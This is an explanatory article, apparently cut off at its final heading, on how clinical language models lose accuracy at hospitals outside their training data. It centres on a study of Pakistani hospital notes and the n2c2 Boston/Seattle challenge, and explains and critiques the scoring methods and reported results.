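# Language models on a hospital's own records: the loss of accuracy away from the training data and the effect of local fine-tuning

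## Clinical notes, language models and how they are tested

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital file on a patient. Some of it is coded fields, such as a diagnosis code, a drug code or a laboratory value with its unit. The rest is free text, the notes that doctors and nurses type in their own words. Language models can turn those notes into data that a computer can search and count, and since 2019 researchers have released several that score well on public collections of notes from American hospitals. The same models often do much worse at a hospital whose notes they were not trained on. Researchers measure that loss on two main tasks with a handful of scores, and the scores have quirks that affect how to interpret a figure such as "a drop of 20 points".

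### What a note contains

*Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) uses discharge summaries and SOAP notes from a Pakistani hospital network. A discharge summary records the diagnoses, procedures and drugs from a whole hospital stay, and the instructions for after the patient goes home. A SOAP note is named after its four parts: subjective (what the patient or carer reports), objective (examination findings, laboratory results and imaging), assessment (the diagnosis and list of problems) and plan (treatment and follow-up).

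The writing under these headings is often abbreviated. A plan might read "c/w metformin 500 BD, rpt HbA1c 3/12", which means continue metformin 500 mg twice a day and repeat the HbA1c test (a blood test of average sugar levels) in three months. A reader used to American dates could mistake "3/12" for March 12.

American record systems keep adding coded fields for clinicians to fill in, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *A large language model for electronic health records* that it is still hard to get clinicians to use them because they mean extra work. Typing a sentence is more convenient. As a result, according to Hasheminasab and colleagues, only the notes give a good account of family history, adverse drug events and patients' social conditions. Record systems also share no standard for how clinicians should write this information.

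### Concept extraction

Concept extraction means marking the phrases in a note that name something of medical interest and giving each one a type. Suppose the types are problem, test and treatment, and a note reads "Chest X-ray showed mild pulmonary oedema; started furosemide and oxygen." (Pulmonary oedema is fluid in the lungs, and furosemide is a drug that helps clear it.) A program first splits the sentence into tokens, which here are words and punctuation marks. Each token then gets one label in the Beginning-Inside-Outside (BIO) scheme: B for the first token of a concept, I for any further token of the same concept, and O for a token outside every concept. The last column below shows the output of an imaginary model that makes some mistakes.

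| Token | Correct label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | B-test | B-test |
| X-ray | I-test | I-test |
| showed | O | O |
| mild | B-problem | O |
| pulmonary | I-problem | B-problem |
| oedema | I-problem | I-problem |
| ; | O | O |
| started | O | O |
| furosemide | B-treatment | B-treatment |
| and | O | O |
| oxygen | B-treatment | O |
| . | O | O |

The sentence contains four concepts. The model marked three phrases, and two of them ("Chest X-ray" and "furosemide") are exactly right. It cut "mild" off the problem and missed "oxygen" altogether. Precision, the share of marked items that are right, is 2/3, or 0.67. Recall, the share of true items that the model marked, is 2/4, or 0.50. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

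F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / 1.17 = 0.57

This way of counting gives no credit for "pulmonary oedema", an answer few doctors would object to. The rule is still common. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, counted a concept as correct only if both its boundaries and its type matched, and so did Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *BioBERT*. Counting single tokens is more lenient. In the example, seven tokens should have had a B or I label. The model put one on five tokens and got four of them right, which gives an F1 of 0.67 for the same output. Hasheminasab and colleagues describe F1 as a measure of token-level classification. F1 scores from different studies may therefore not be on the same scale, so a drop within one study is safer to interpret than a difference between two studies.

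Plain accuracy, the share of all tokens with the right label, is a poor measure of a model. The imaginary model gets 9 of 12 tokens right, or 75%, and accuracy overstates performance far more on real notes, because most of their tokens belong to no concept. *Pooling annotated corpora for clinical concept extraction* reports that only 10.9% of tokens in *i2b2 2010*, a widely used set of American notes, are part of the name of a medical problem. A model that never marked a problem would have 89% accuracy on problems and a recall of zero.

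### Clinical question answering

In clinical question answering, a doctor can ask whether a patient has ever taken insulin instead of reading forty notes. The answer has to come from that patient's own record, whereas general medical questions can be answered from journals or websites. Bardhan, Roberts and Wang (2023) point out in *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* that a program therefore cannot combine several articles and choose the consensus answer. Shorthand in the notes can also cause errors, since "pt" may stand for "patient" or "physical therapy".

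Pampari, Raghavan and colleagues (2018), in *emrQA*, collected questions from doctors and found that test results were the most common subject, at 11% of question templates, ahead of drugs for a given problem (9%) and whether the patient has a given problem (8%). One sample question asks whether the patient has ever had an abnormal BMI. The reference answer, against which a model's answer is marked, is a line from the note that doesn't include the word "yes": "BMI: 33.4 Obese, high risk". Writing and answering such questions by hand takes a lot of work. For *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (2018), eleven medical students wrote 5,696 questions on 71 patient records and answered 1,747 of them.

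Scoring a free-text answer is harder than scoring a label. BLEU and ROUGE-L, two scores from 0 to 1, compare an answer's wording with that of a reference. Suppose the question is which blood thinner a patient takes and at what dose. The reference reads "the patient now takes warfarin 5 mg once daily", and a model answers "she is on warfarin 5 mg every day". The answer is correct, but it scores low on both because only three of its eight words appear in the nine-word reference.

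BLEU starts from the share of the answer's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. Here the shares are 3/8, 2/7, 1/6 and 0/5. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, times a penalty if the answer is shorter than the reference:

BLEU = exp(1 − r/c) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the answer. The penalty is mild, exp(1 − 9/8) = 0.88. But no run of four words matches, so the product is zero and BLEU is zero. Some programs smooth the zero into a small positive number, and some stop at shorter runs. Stopping at pairs would give 0.88 × √(3/8 × 2/7) = 0.29, still a dismal mark for a correct answer.

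ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the example, that sequence is "warfarin 5 mg". Recall is 0.33 (three of the reference's nine words), precision is 0.38 (three of the answer's eight), and their harmonic mean is 0.35.

If the model's answer is "the patient now takes warfarin 50 mg once daily", the dose is ten times too high and could kill the patient, yet the answer scores 0.60 on BLEU and 0.89 on ROUGE-L. Hasheminasab and colleagues, who use both scores, acknowledge that the scores mainly capture surface similarity. A fall in BLEU at a new hospital can therefore mean wrong answers or right answers in different words, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

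Even two measures that both sound strict can give very different results for the same answers. Yang and colleagues tested BioBERT, described below, on questions about medication. Only 25% of its answers matched the reference exactly, but their F1 score, which gives credit for partial overlap, was 0.70.

### How the models learn, and what they can output

Most models in this field are based on BERT, a general language model that Google released in 2018. They are trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses unlabeled text, so the training data can run to billions of words. In the version that Yang and colleagues used, a program hides 15% of the tokens, the model predicts them from the words on either side, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its numerical weights) to improve the predictions.

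Fine-tuning comes second and needs labelled examples of one task, usually a few hundred notes. For concept extraction, researchers add a final layer that gives every token a score c for each possible BIO label. Three types of concept make seven possible labels (a B and an I for each type, plus O), and nine types make nineteen. The probability of label i is

P(i) = exp(cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ)

and the training penalty for each token is −log P of the correct label. Question answering can use the same machinery. Yang and colleagues added two layers, one to predict where in the note the answer starts and one to predict where it ends. Their model could take in only 512 tokens at a time, question included, so they slid a window of 446 tokens along each note with an overlap of 50. An average note in *emrQA*, the largest question collection, has 3,825 tokens, which makes ten windows at least.

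A model of this type attaches labels to existing text. It can mark the wrong words, but it cannot paraphrase or output a drug that appears nowhere in the note. A generative model, such as the GPT models, produces new text one token at a time. The University of Florida's health system has supplied notes for both GatorTron, which labels text as BERT does, and GatorTronGPT, which generates text and has up to 20 billion parameters. *UF-HOBI at "Discharge Me!"* (2024) used GatorTronGPT to draft sections of discharge summaries. If the reference text was copied from the note, output that copies the note matches it easily, while a generative model that rephrases the note gets a lower BLEU score.

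Four labelling models appear repeatedly in studies of transfer between hospitals. The table gives their sizes and training texts, taken from the models' own papers except for ClinicalBERT's size, which comes from a later comparison by Yang and colleagues.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 2019 | 110 million | BERT's general text, then up to 18 billion words of biomedical abstracts and articles |
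| ClinicalBERT | 2019 | 110 million | BERT or BioBERT, then about 2 million notes from one Boston hospital |
| BioMegatron | 2020 | 345 million (smallest version) | 6.1 billion words of biomedical abstracts and articles |
| GatorTron base | 2022 | 345 million | over 90 billion words, of which more than 82 billion come from University of Florida notes |

Hasheminasab and colleagues list slightly different sizes for three of them, and 135 million parameters for ClinicalBERT. The difference for ClinicalBERT is too large to be due to rounding and may mean that they used another model with the same name.

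These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use them. *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models* ran GatorTron base alongside Meta's LLaMA 3.1. Successive models have brought modest gains. On the i2b2 2010 notes, Alsentzer and colleagues measured an F1 of 83.5 (on a scale of 100) for plain BERT, 86.5 for BioBERT and 87.8 for their best ClinicalBERT variant. Yang and colleagues later reached 88.9 with GatorTron base and 90.0 with a version of 8.9 billion parameters, about 25 times the size. The largest gain, 3 points, came with the move from general English (BERT) to biomedical English (BioBERT).

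Shin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *BioMegatron*, also found that model size was not the main factor in concept extraction. Performance depended most on the vocabulary, the stock of word pieces into which a model splits its text. BERT's general vocabulary breaks "tachyarrhythmias" (abnormally fast heart rhythms) into eight pieces, while a vocabulary built from biomedical text breaks it into two. They also reported that the choice between labelling each piece and labelling the whole phrase could change F1 by about 2 points, which is at least as large as some differences between published models.

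### The three benchmark collections

Nearly all of these scores come from three public collections, which researchers can download under a data use agreement. The i2b2 2010 collection (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) has labels for problems, tests and treatments. Three American hospital groups contributed notes, according to *Data Sets*, the official list of the successor programme, n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges). One of them, in Pittsburgh, has since dropped out, and *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* counts 170 training notes and 256 test notes in the remaining collection, with 47,684 labelled concepts in total. The n2c2 2018 collection consists of 505 discharge summaries with nine labels: drug, strength, form, dosage, frequency, route, duration, reason and adverse drug event, which n2c2 defines as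 an injury from a medical intervention related to a drug. The third collection, emrQA, is for question answering and has 455,837 question-answer pairs on 2,425 notes. Pampari and colleagues generated the pairs from existing i2b2 labels. The answers are whole lines of the note, and *Clinical Reading Comprehension* (2020) found that these lines are often broken sentences. Bardhan and colleagues nonetheless found that emrQA was by far the most popular set of its kind.

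### Internal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on held-out notes from the same source as its training notes. One example is fine-tuning a model on the 170 training notes of i2b2 2010 and testing it on the other 256. External validation tests a model on notes from a source that supplied no training notes. This exposes the model to dataset shift, which is any difference between its training data and the data it is used on.

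Hasheminasab and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on the American collections and tested them on American and Pakistani notes, then fine-tuned them on Pakistani notes and tested them on both again. In concept extraction, the American-trained models scored between 15 and 26 F1 points lower on the Pakistani notes than on the American ones. The second round of fine-tuning helps check whether the Pakistani notes were merely harder, since locally trained models should then struggle with them too.

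These definitions consider only the notes used for fine-tuning, but a model may already have seen the test hospital's notes in pretraining. The 505 summaries of n2c2 2018 come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Hurtful Words* (2020) describes it as covering 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns admitted between 2001 and 2012. All of ClinicalBERT's hospital text comes from MIMIC-III, as does some of GatorTron's. Alsentzer and colleagues, who developed ClinicalBERT, did not remove the notes that also appear in test collections, because they judged that a few hundred among two million would have little effect. They are probably right about the individual notes, particularly since pretraining uses no labels. But pretraining also exposed ClinicalBERT to the house style of the hospital that wrote the n2c2 test set, an advantage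 it will have at no other hospital. Its developers list the reliance on a single institution among its limitations.

An external test usually involves new annotators as well as new notes. Four physician assistant students and three nurses labelled the n2c2 summaries. In Pakistan, six clinicians, including resident doctors, decided each label by majority vote. Two such teams can easily differ over whether to include "mild" when labelling "mild pulmonary oedema". A model trained on one team's labels then loses points when scored against the other's, even where it has identified and located the problem correctly.

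## A study of Pakistani hospital notes

The Pakistani notes come from the Shaukat Khanum Memorial Cancer Hospital and Research Centre, a hospital network that covers 70 cities. Researchers there and at the University of Oxford tested whether publicly available clinical BERT models would work on the network's records. Hasheminasab and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 120 local notes recovered most of the points that American-trained models lost there. They attribute the loss to bias in models built on data from rich countries, but their experiment can't show that, because the American and Pakistani notes differ in many other ways, including who labelled them.

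### The notes and the labels

The authors say the network's database has 8.2 million registered patients. A news item from NDORMS, the Oxford department involved, gives about 250,000 patient records, as does *Fair Safe Medical AI*, Grand Challenges' summary of the Gates Foundation grant that funded the study. The discrepancy matters little for the results because the experiment used only 200 notes.

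The team drew those notes at random from between January 2020 and November 2021, one per patient. The sample contained 150 SOAP notes and 50 discharge summaries. Of the patients, 54% were women and 89% were adults.

Six clinicians labelled the notes under the three-label scheme of i2b2 2010 and the nine-label scheme of n2c2 2018. They also labelled them for question answering, for which the American counterpart is emrQA. A supervising doctor then checked the labels. The paper does not report whether the clinicians followed the American annotators' guidelines or how often the six agreed with one another.

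The Pakistani notes are also much shorter. For the three-label task, the team counted 140,841 tokens in its 200 notes and 1,314,036 in the 426 notes of i2b2 2010. If both counts used the same method, the Pakistani notes average about 700 tokens each and the i2b2 notes about 3,100.

### Four combinations of training and test notes

With two sources of training notes and two of test notes, each model has four scores per task, and each score answers a different question:

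- American training, American test: how well does the model do on the kind of notes it learned from? Developers usually publish this score.
- American training, Pakistani test: what would the hospital in Lahore get if it downloaded the model and used it as it is?
- Pakistani training, Pakistani test: what would it get after local fine-tuning?
- Pakistani training, American test: does the locally tuned model still work in the United States?

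For the three-label task, the team used 152 American notes for training, 18 for monitoring the training and 256 for testing. For the nine-label task, it used 163, 41 and 204. It used 120, 20 and 60 Pakistani notes for both tasks. The team also tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) without fine-tuning it, and it did better on the Pakistani notes than on the American ones.

### The scores

In the table below, each arrow points from the source of the training notes to the source of the test notes.

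| Task and model | US → US | US → Pakistan | Pakistan → Pakistan | Pakistan → US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labels (F1)** | | | | |
| GatorTron base | 0.8375 | 0.5801 | 0.7819 | 0.4226 |
| BioMegatron | 0.8655 | 0.7108 | 0.8334 | 0.5776 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.8701 | 0.6861 | 0.8142 | 0.6223 |
| BioBERT | 0.8665 | 0.6974 | 0.8318 | 0.5930 |
| **Nine labels (F1)** | | | | |
| GatorTron base | 0.9590 | 0.7823 | 0.8575 | 0.6515 |
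| BioMegatron | 0.9510 | 0.7797 | 0.9146 | 0.6837 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.9388 | 0.7823 | 0.9031 | 0.7116 |
| BioBERT | 0.9576 | 0.7660 | 0.9112 | 0.6784 |
| **Question answering (ROUGE-L)** | | | | |
| GatorTron base | 0.9532 | 0.5587 | 0.8966 | 0.5584 |
| BioMegatron | 0.9534 | 0.6037 | 0.8766 | 0.5666 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.9336 | 0.2909 | 0.7911 | 0.3538 |
| BioBERT | 0.9502 | 0.3820 | 0.8408 | 0.4254 |

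The loss of 15 to 26 F1 points in concept extraction was measured on the three-label task. With nine labels, the American-trained models lost 16 to 19 points. BioMegatron had the smallest loss on the three-label task, but even that is large in practice. In the Pakistani notes, about a third of the phrases its American-trained version marked were wrong (precision 0.66), and it missed 23% of the true concepts (recall 0.77). After local fine-tuning, 17% of the phrases it marked were wrong, and it missed 17% of the concepts.

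Question-answering scores fell further, by 35 to 64 points on ROUGE-L and 40 to 68 points on BLEU. ClinicalBERT did worst on both measures, and its BLEU score fell from 0.89 on American questions to 0.20 on Pakistani ones.

The losses are too large to be plausibly explained by chance. Each score has an interval of uncertainty, which for F1 on the Pakistani notes is usually 2 to 4 points wide. These intervals are too wide to rank models with close scores, such as BioMegatron (0.833) and BioBERT (0.832) after local fine-tuning on three labels.

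The team also compared errors label by label for GatorTron, the model whose score fell most with three labels. Its error rates differed between the two countries for every label, but least for the first word of a treatment. With nine labels, the smallest differences were for the first word of a drug name, form or frequency, and for the later words of a duration or frequency. Terms such as "tablet" and "twice daily" probably vary less between hospitals than descriptions of symptoms do, which may explain these smaller differences.

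### How much of the loss local notes recovered

The share of the loss recovered is the gain from local fine-tuning divided by the original drop. For GatorTron with three labels,

share = (0.7819 − 0.5801) / (0.8375 − 0.5801) = 0.2018 / 0.2574 = 78%

and for its ROUGE-L score in question answering,

share = (0.8966 − 0.5587) / (0.9532 − 0.5587) = 0.3379 / 0.3945 = 86%.

The next table gives the same calculation for all four models, with the gain and the drop in points.

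| Model | Three labels | Nine labels | Question answering (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron base | 20.2 of 25.7 (78%) | 7.5 of 17.7 (43%) | 33.8 of 39.5 (86%) |
| BioMegatron | 12.3 of 15.5 (79%) | 13.5 of 17.1 (79%) | 27.3 of 35.0 (78%) |
| ClinicalBERT | 12.8 of 18.4 (70%) | 12.1 of 15.7 (77%) | 50.0 of 64.3 (78%) |
| BioBERT | 13.4 of 16.9 (79%) | 14.5 of 19.2 (76%) | 45.9 of 56.8 (81%) |

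Eleven of the twelve shares lie between 70% and 86%. BLEU gives nearly the same result for question answering, 77% to 86%. This is encouraging for a hospital that wants to use these models, because 120 labelled notes is a small training set.

The shares are only rough estimates, because the drop compares scores on two different sets of test notes, and one set may be harder than the other. If local training could raise GatorTron's three-label score on the Pakistani notes to 0.80 at most, the repairable loss would be 22 points, and the model would have recovered 92% of it. If the score could reach 0.95, the model would have recovered only 55% of the repairable loss.

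The study's results are mixed on whether the Pakistani or the American notes are harder. Locally tuned models scored lower on Pakistani notes than American-trained models did on American notes, which could mean that the Pakistani notes are harder or that the local models had less training text. But ChatGPT scored higher on the Pakistani notes than on the American ones, which suggests the Pakistani notes are easier.

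The gain is firmer evidence than the share because it compares two versions of a model on the same 60 notes. But the same six clinicians labelled both the local training notes and the local test notes, so the gain could come from learning how the hospital writes its notes, how these clinicians label them, or both. Only the first matters to a doctor who wants the model to identify the right drug in the right note.

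The authors report in the abstract that F1 fell by "at least 15%" and that local fine-tuning raised it by 7.5% to 15%. Both figures are in percentage points. The smallest fall with three labels was BioMegatron's, from 0.8655 to 0.7108, which is 15 points but 18% of its starting score. GatorTron lost 31% of its starting score. The range for the gain also covers only the nine-label task, where the gains run from 7.5 to 14.5 points. With three labels they run from 12 to 20 points, so the abstract understates the gain on that task.

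### Computing time

The fine-tuning was cheap. The team rented one Nvidia A100, a graphics processor common in AI work, through a paid Google Colaboratory account. These are its approximate times, which appear to be per model:

| Task | Fine-tuning on American notes | Fine-tuning on Pakistani notes |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 2.1 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Nine labels | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Question answering | 12 hours | 3 hours |

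Adapting one model to the hospital for all three tasks therefore took a little under six hours. Testing took 10 to 15 minutes for concept extraction and 30 to 60 minutes for question answering. Pretraining takes far longer. Yang and colleagues needed about six days on 992 A100s, or roughly 143,000 processor-hours, to pretrain the largest version of GatorTron. The Pakistani study used the base version, which is far smaller and must have needed much less computation, but no hospital would pretrain even that model to avoid losing a few F1 points.

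The clinicians' time is probably the larger expense. Hasheminasab and colleagues say that labelling is time-consuming and demanding for busy experts, and that this makes it hard to build such models quickly. They don't report how many hours the six clinicians spent on it.

### Bias or mismatch

The project set out to find bias by comparing models trained on Pakistani records with models trained on public collections of patient records. NDORMS explains on its project page that the public collections overrepresent rich countries, so models trained on them may be less accurate elsewhere. The authors conclude in the published article that the results reveal "data-driven biases" in medical models trained mostly on data from high-income settings. Faisal Sultan, who led the work in Pakistan, told NDORMS that models trained on global data had "created bias in the results". In the blog post *Ensuring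 Equity in AI*, team members Khalid, Hasheminasab and Eade (2025) likewise argued that biases in models trained on data from the Global North (the rich countries) limit the models' usefulness in South Asia.

The models are biased in the weak sense that they fit the American notes they learned from. The stronger claim is that they put hospitals in the Global South (the poorer countries, mainly in Asia, Africa and Latin America) at a particular disadvantage. The study can't support this claim because it doesn't test whether accuracy drops more in Pakistan than at a hospital in a rich country that was also outside the training data.

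The team could easily have tested for a drop between American hospitals, because the i2b2 2010 collection still contains notes from two American hospital groups. They could have fine-tuned on one group's notes and tested on the other's. A drop of 3 points would have made the drop of 15 to 26 points in Pakistan look like a real divide, while a drop of 15 points would have made the word "bias" hard to defend.

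The scores in the opposite direction weaken the stronger claim. Models tuned on Pakistani notes did badly on American notes, with F1 between 0.42 and 0.62 for three labels and between 0.65 and 0.71 for nine. Their scores fell by 19 to 36 points with three labels and 19 to 23 with nine. In all eight combinations of model and labelling scheme, scores fell more from Pakistani to American notes than from American to Pakistani notes. Question answering was an exception, with drops of 31 to 44 ROUGE-L points towards American notes and 35 to 64 towards Pakistani notes, although GatorTron's scores on the other country's notes were almost identical in both directions, at 0.5587 and 0.5584.

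The locally tuned models had less text to learn from than the American-trained versions, which alone could explain their poor performance on American notes. But both had the same pretraining, which included American hospital notes and English-language journals. This pretraining didn't help the locally tuned models much on American notes. If it had tied them firmly to American medicine, one would expect some of that effect to survive a couple of hours of fine-tuning.

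The types of error suggest that part of the mismatch lies in the labels. When American-trained BioMegatron was tested on the Pakistani notes with three labels, its precision fell by 20 points and its recall by 10. When the locally tuned version was tested on the American notes, precision fell by 20 points and recall by 30. Under both labeling schemes, all four models lost more precision than recall when moved to the Pakistani notes, and more recall than precision when moved to the American ones.

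Models trained on American notes marked many phrases that the Pakistani clinicians had left unlabelled, and models trained on Pakistani notes missed many phrases that the American annotators had labelled. This could happen if the Pakistani clinicians labelled more sparingly, or if the Pakistani notes contain fewer concepts per line, since a model trained on such notes will mark less. Relabelling a few dozen American notes in Pakistan would help separate the two explanations.

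The American and Pakistani notes differ in more than country and labelling team. The nine-label American notes come from intensive care in Boston, in 2012 or earlier. Three quarters of the Pakistani notes are short SOAP notes from a cancer network during the COVID-19 pandemic. The same models might well have done poorly on an American cancer centre's SOAP notes from 2021. The paper pools its results for the two types of note, so readers can't check whether the American-trained models did better on the Pakistani discharge summaries, which are closer to the American notes.

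One comparison within the study gives some support to the authors' view. Of the four models, only GatorTron and ClinicalBERT were pretrained on American hospital notes. If familiarity with American hospitals is a handicap abroad, GatorTron should drop more than BioMegatron, which is about the same size, and ClinicalBERT should drop more than BioBERT. Both did with three labels and in question answering, where ClinicalBERT lost 64 ROUGE-L points and BioBERT lost 57. With nine labels, GatorTron lost about half a point more than BioMegatron, but ClinicalBERT lost less than BioBERT, although ClinicalBERT's nine-label scores are suspect for other reasons. The evidence is thin because there are only two pairs of models and the gaps are mostly small. The American notes also came from hospitals in Florida and Boston, and notes from London or Berlin might differ from them as much as the Pakistani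 notes do.

The grant summary gives health disparities among women and children as a motive for the work and commits the project to validation on Pakistani COVID-19 data. The article has no separate scores for women, children or COVID-19 patients, so it doesn't show whether the models perform differently for these groups within Pakistan. Only about seven of the 60 test notes would come from patients under 19, too few to support a conclusion about them.

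The American-trained models would give a doctor in Lahore the same wrong labels whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If models fail specifically in poorer countries, the obvious response is more training data from those countries. If they fail at almost any new hospital, a Pakistani dataset might not help even the next hospital in Pakistan, and each hospital would need to test the models and perhaps fine-tune them itself. The study recommends local evaluation and fine-tuning, which is sensible in either case.

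### Errors and gaps in the reporting

The article is inconsistent about several details, including the size of the test set. According to the text, the Pakistani notes were split randomly into 80% for training and 20% for testing, which would give 40 test notes. According to the table of datasets, the split was 60% for training, 10% for monitoring and 30% for testing, which would give 60. The table is more specific and is probably right.

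GatorTron and ClinicalBERT have identical scores when trained on American data and tested on Pakistani notes with nine labels. Their precision, recall, F1 and accuracy match to four decimal places, and so do both ends of all four intervals. Two different models would not produce twelve identical numbers, so one set must be a copying error.

ClinicalBERT's accuracy on the American nine-label notes is also wrong. The article gives it as 0.9934, which is outside its stated interval of 0.9859 to 0.9875 and identical to GatorTron's accuracy on the same test. This suggests that GatorTron's numbers were entered in ClinicalBERT's column, perhaps both here and on the test with the duplicated scores. The effect is limited, since the other two models scored 0.78 and 0.77 on that test and ClinicalBERT's true F1 is probably close to that. But the abstract's lowest figure for the gain, 7.5 points, depends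 on one of the duplicated scores.

GatorTron's three-label results deserve more suspicion because they include the largest drop in concept extraction. In the study, GatorTron scored 0.838 on the American i2b2 2010 notes, more than 5 points below the 0.889 that Yang and colleagues obtained with the same model on the same collection. The other three models scored within a point of the results in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Oddly, GatorTron also has the lowest F1 but the highest accuracy in three of the four three-label combinations. Perhaps its fine-tuning went badly, or the team's software split the text differently for this model. It is safer to quote the three-label results without GatorTron, which show a drop of 15 to 18 points and a gain of 12 to 13 points from local fine-tuning.

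The study's nine-label F1 scores on n2c2 2018 are between 0.94 and 0.96, while Yang and colleagues reported scores between 0.87 and 0.89 for the same four models. A gap of 7 or 8 points for every model is more likely to come from the scoring method or the choice of notes than from better training. For example, giving credit for single tokens instead of whole concepts would raise the scores. The article also lists only 408 of the collection's 505 files, without explanation. The nine-label and three-label drops may therefore not be on the same scale, which makes them a poor basis for judging which task transferred better.

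For question answering, the main text does not give the number of Pakistani questions, and it is unclear how the models answered them. The authors attribute the longer training times to a "sequence-generation objective", which would be unusual for BERT-type models. If they added a way to generate text, the article should describe it, because it could substantially affect the BLEU and ROUGE-L scores.

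The times reported for fine-tuning come from single runs, and the scores probably do too. A second run with a different random starting point can produce a somewhat different model, and intervals calculated from one model's output don't include that variation. It is very unlikely to explain a 15-point drop in four models at once, but it could easily affect differences of a point or two between models. A larger limitation is that all 60 test notes come from one network, so the results estimate performance at Shaukat Khanum and are only weak evidence about other hospitals in Pakistan.

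### The 2024 preprint

An earlier version of the study, *Assessing equitable use of large language models for clinical decision support* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, June 2024), concluded that the public models were "biased" when used in a real clinical setting. The 2026 article calls them "unreliable" in the same place. The 2024 results section described the drop as a sign of bias in the models, while the 2026 one describes it as a sign of "performance incompatibility" between datasets, with bias in the training data as the likely cause. The newer wording is closer to what the experiment can support, although the article's conclusion still refers to biases.

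The preprint's abstract also contained a more serious error, which overstated the benefit of local fine-tuning by several points. It listed gains of 16 to 27 points in three-label F1, 21 to 31 in precision and 11 to 21 in recall, but the gains in the preprint's own table were 12 to 20, 18 to 25 and 6 to 14. The abstract's figures are close to the drops between American and Pakistani notes (15 to 26 for F1, 20 to 30 for precision and 10 to 20 for recall), so the authors seem to have reported the loss as the improvement.

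The 2026 article drops two other claims from the preprint. The preprint said the models were fine-tuned within a federated learning framework, in which hospitals train a shared model without handing over their patients' data. It also described fine-tuning them on Google's servers with data from one hospital network. The 2026 article mentions federated learning only as an idea for future work. The preprint also suggested that local tuning could reduce hallucination, the production of made-up content, but neither version tested this.

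The tables of scores hardly changed in the twenty months between the preprint and the published article. The authors corrected one impossible interval, for BioMegatron's F1 on the American nine-label notes, which had run from 0.9546 to 0.9546. The duplicated scores and ClinicalBERT's stray accuracy appear in both versions.

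## Experiments that use the same labels at several hospitals

Part of the loss in the Pakistani study may come from differences between the labelling teams. Researchers can rule this out by having one team label notes from several hospitals under the same rules. In the best such experiment, with hospitals in Boston and Seattle, models still lost accuracy at the new hospital, but only 4 to 7 points on a fair sample of notes. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on Boston notes lost 16 points in Houston.

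### The Boston and Seattle challenge

In 2022, n2c2 and the University of Washington ran a competition on social history, the part of a note that covers smoking, drinking, drug use, work and housing. Fifteen teams took part. *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner, 2023) reports the results.

The organisers cut the social history sections out of longer notes and gave the teams only those sections. The Boston sections come from discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, the intensive care database, and the Seattle sections come from notes written at two medical centres from 2008 to 2019. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (Dogan, Yu and Peng, 2026) reports an average length of 39 words in Boston and 36 in Seattle. Length is therefore not a problem here, although it is in the Pakistani study.

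For each fact in the text, a system had to mark a trigger and fill in details. In "Smokes 2 packs daily", the trigger is "Smokes", which signals a tobacco event. The status is "current", chosen from a fixed list of none, current and past. The amount is "2 packs" and the frequency is "daily", both copied from the note.

The scoring was lenient where labellers tend to differ. A trigger counted as correct if it had the right type and shared at least one character with the reference trigger, so marking "cocaine" instead of "cocaine use" did not lower a team's trigger score. A status counted as correct if the system chose the right value, whichever words it marked as evidence. Only copied details, such as the amount, had to match word for word.

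Four medical students labelled both sets of notes under the same guidelines. *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning* (Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen, 2020) reports how closely pairs of annotators agreed when they labelled the same 300 notes. For the triggers of the five topics in the competition, Cohen's kappa was between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. All 300 notes came from Boston, so agreement on the Seattle notes could be lower, but the organisers reviewed both sets before the competition to make the labels more uniform.

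The competition had three tests:

- Boston → Boston: train on 1,504 Boston notes and test on another 373.
- Boston → Seattle: train on the same 1,504 notes and test on 2,010 Seattle notes.
- Both → Seattle: train on all 3,514 of those notes and test on another 518 from Seattle.

The table shows the F1 scores of the six teams that did well in both of the first two tests. Kaiser Permanente did not enter the third.

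| Team | Boston → Boston | Boston → Seattle | Both → Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.901 | 0.774 | 0.889 |
| University of Florida | 0.893 | 0.736 | 0.785 |
| Kaiser Permanente Southern California | 0.884 | 0.768 | – |
| Children's Hospital of Philadelphia | 0.879 | 0.766 | 0.881 |
| Philips Research North America | 0.852 | 0.695 | 0.829 |
| University of Texas at San Antonio | 0.837 | 0.699 | 0.860 |

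All six lost between 11 and 16 points in Seattle. Microsoft used T5, which generates text, while Kaiser Permanente and the Philadelphia hospital used BERT models that label it. Their losses differed by at most 1.4 points, so the type of model seems to have made little difference.

Florida's system, which used GatorTron, came second in Boston but fourth in Seattle. It gained only 5 points from the Seattle training notes, and its recall fell from 0.713 to 0.683, even though local examples should not make a system miss more. The Florida team may have been rushed, since it had several separate models to retrain in the two days that teams had between receiving those notes and submitting their results.

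The Boston scores may be slightly inflated. Microsoft had given T5 extra pretraining on MIMIC-III notes, and Kaiser Permanente and the Philadelphia hospital both used ClinicalBERT, which its developers had also pretrained on those notes. No team reported comparable pretraining on Seattle notes.

### Why the drop to 0.774 overstates the loss

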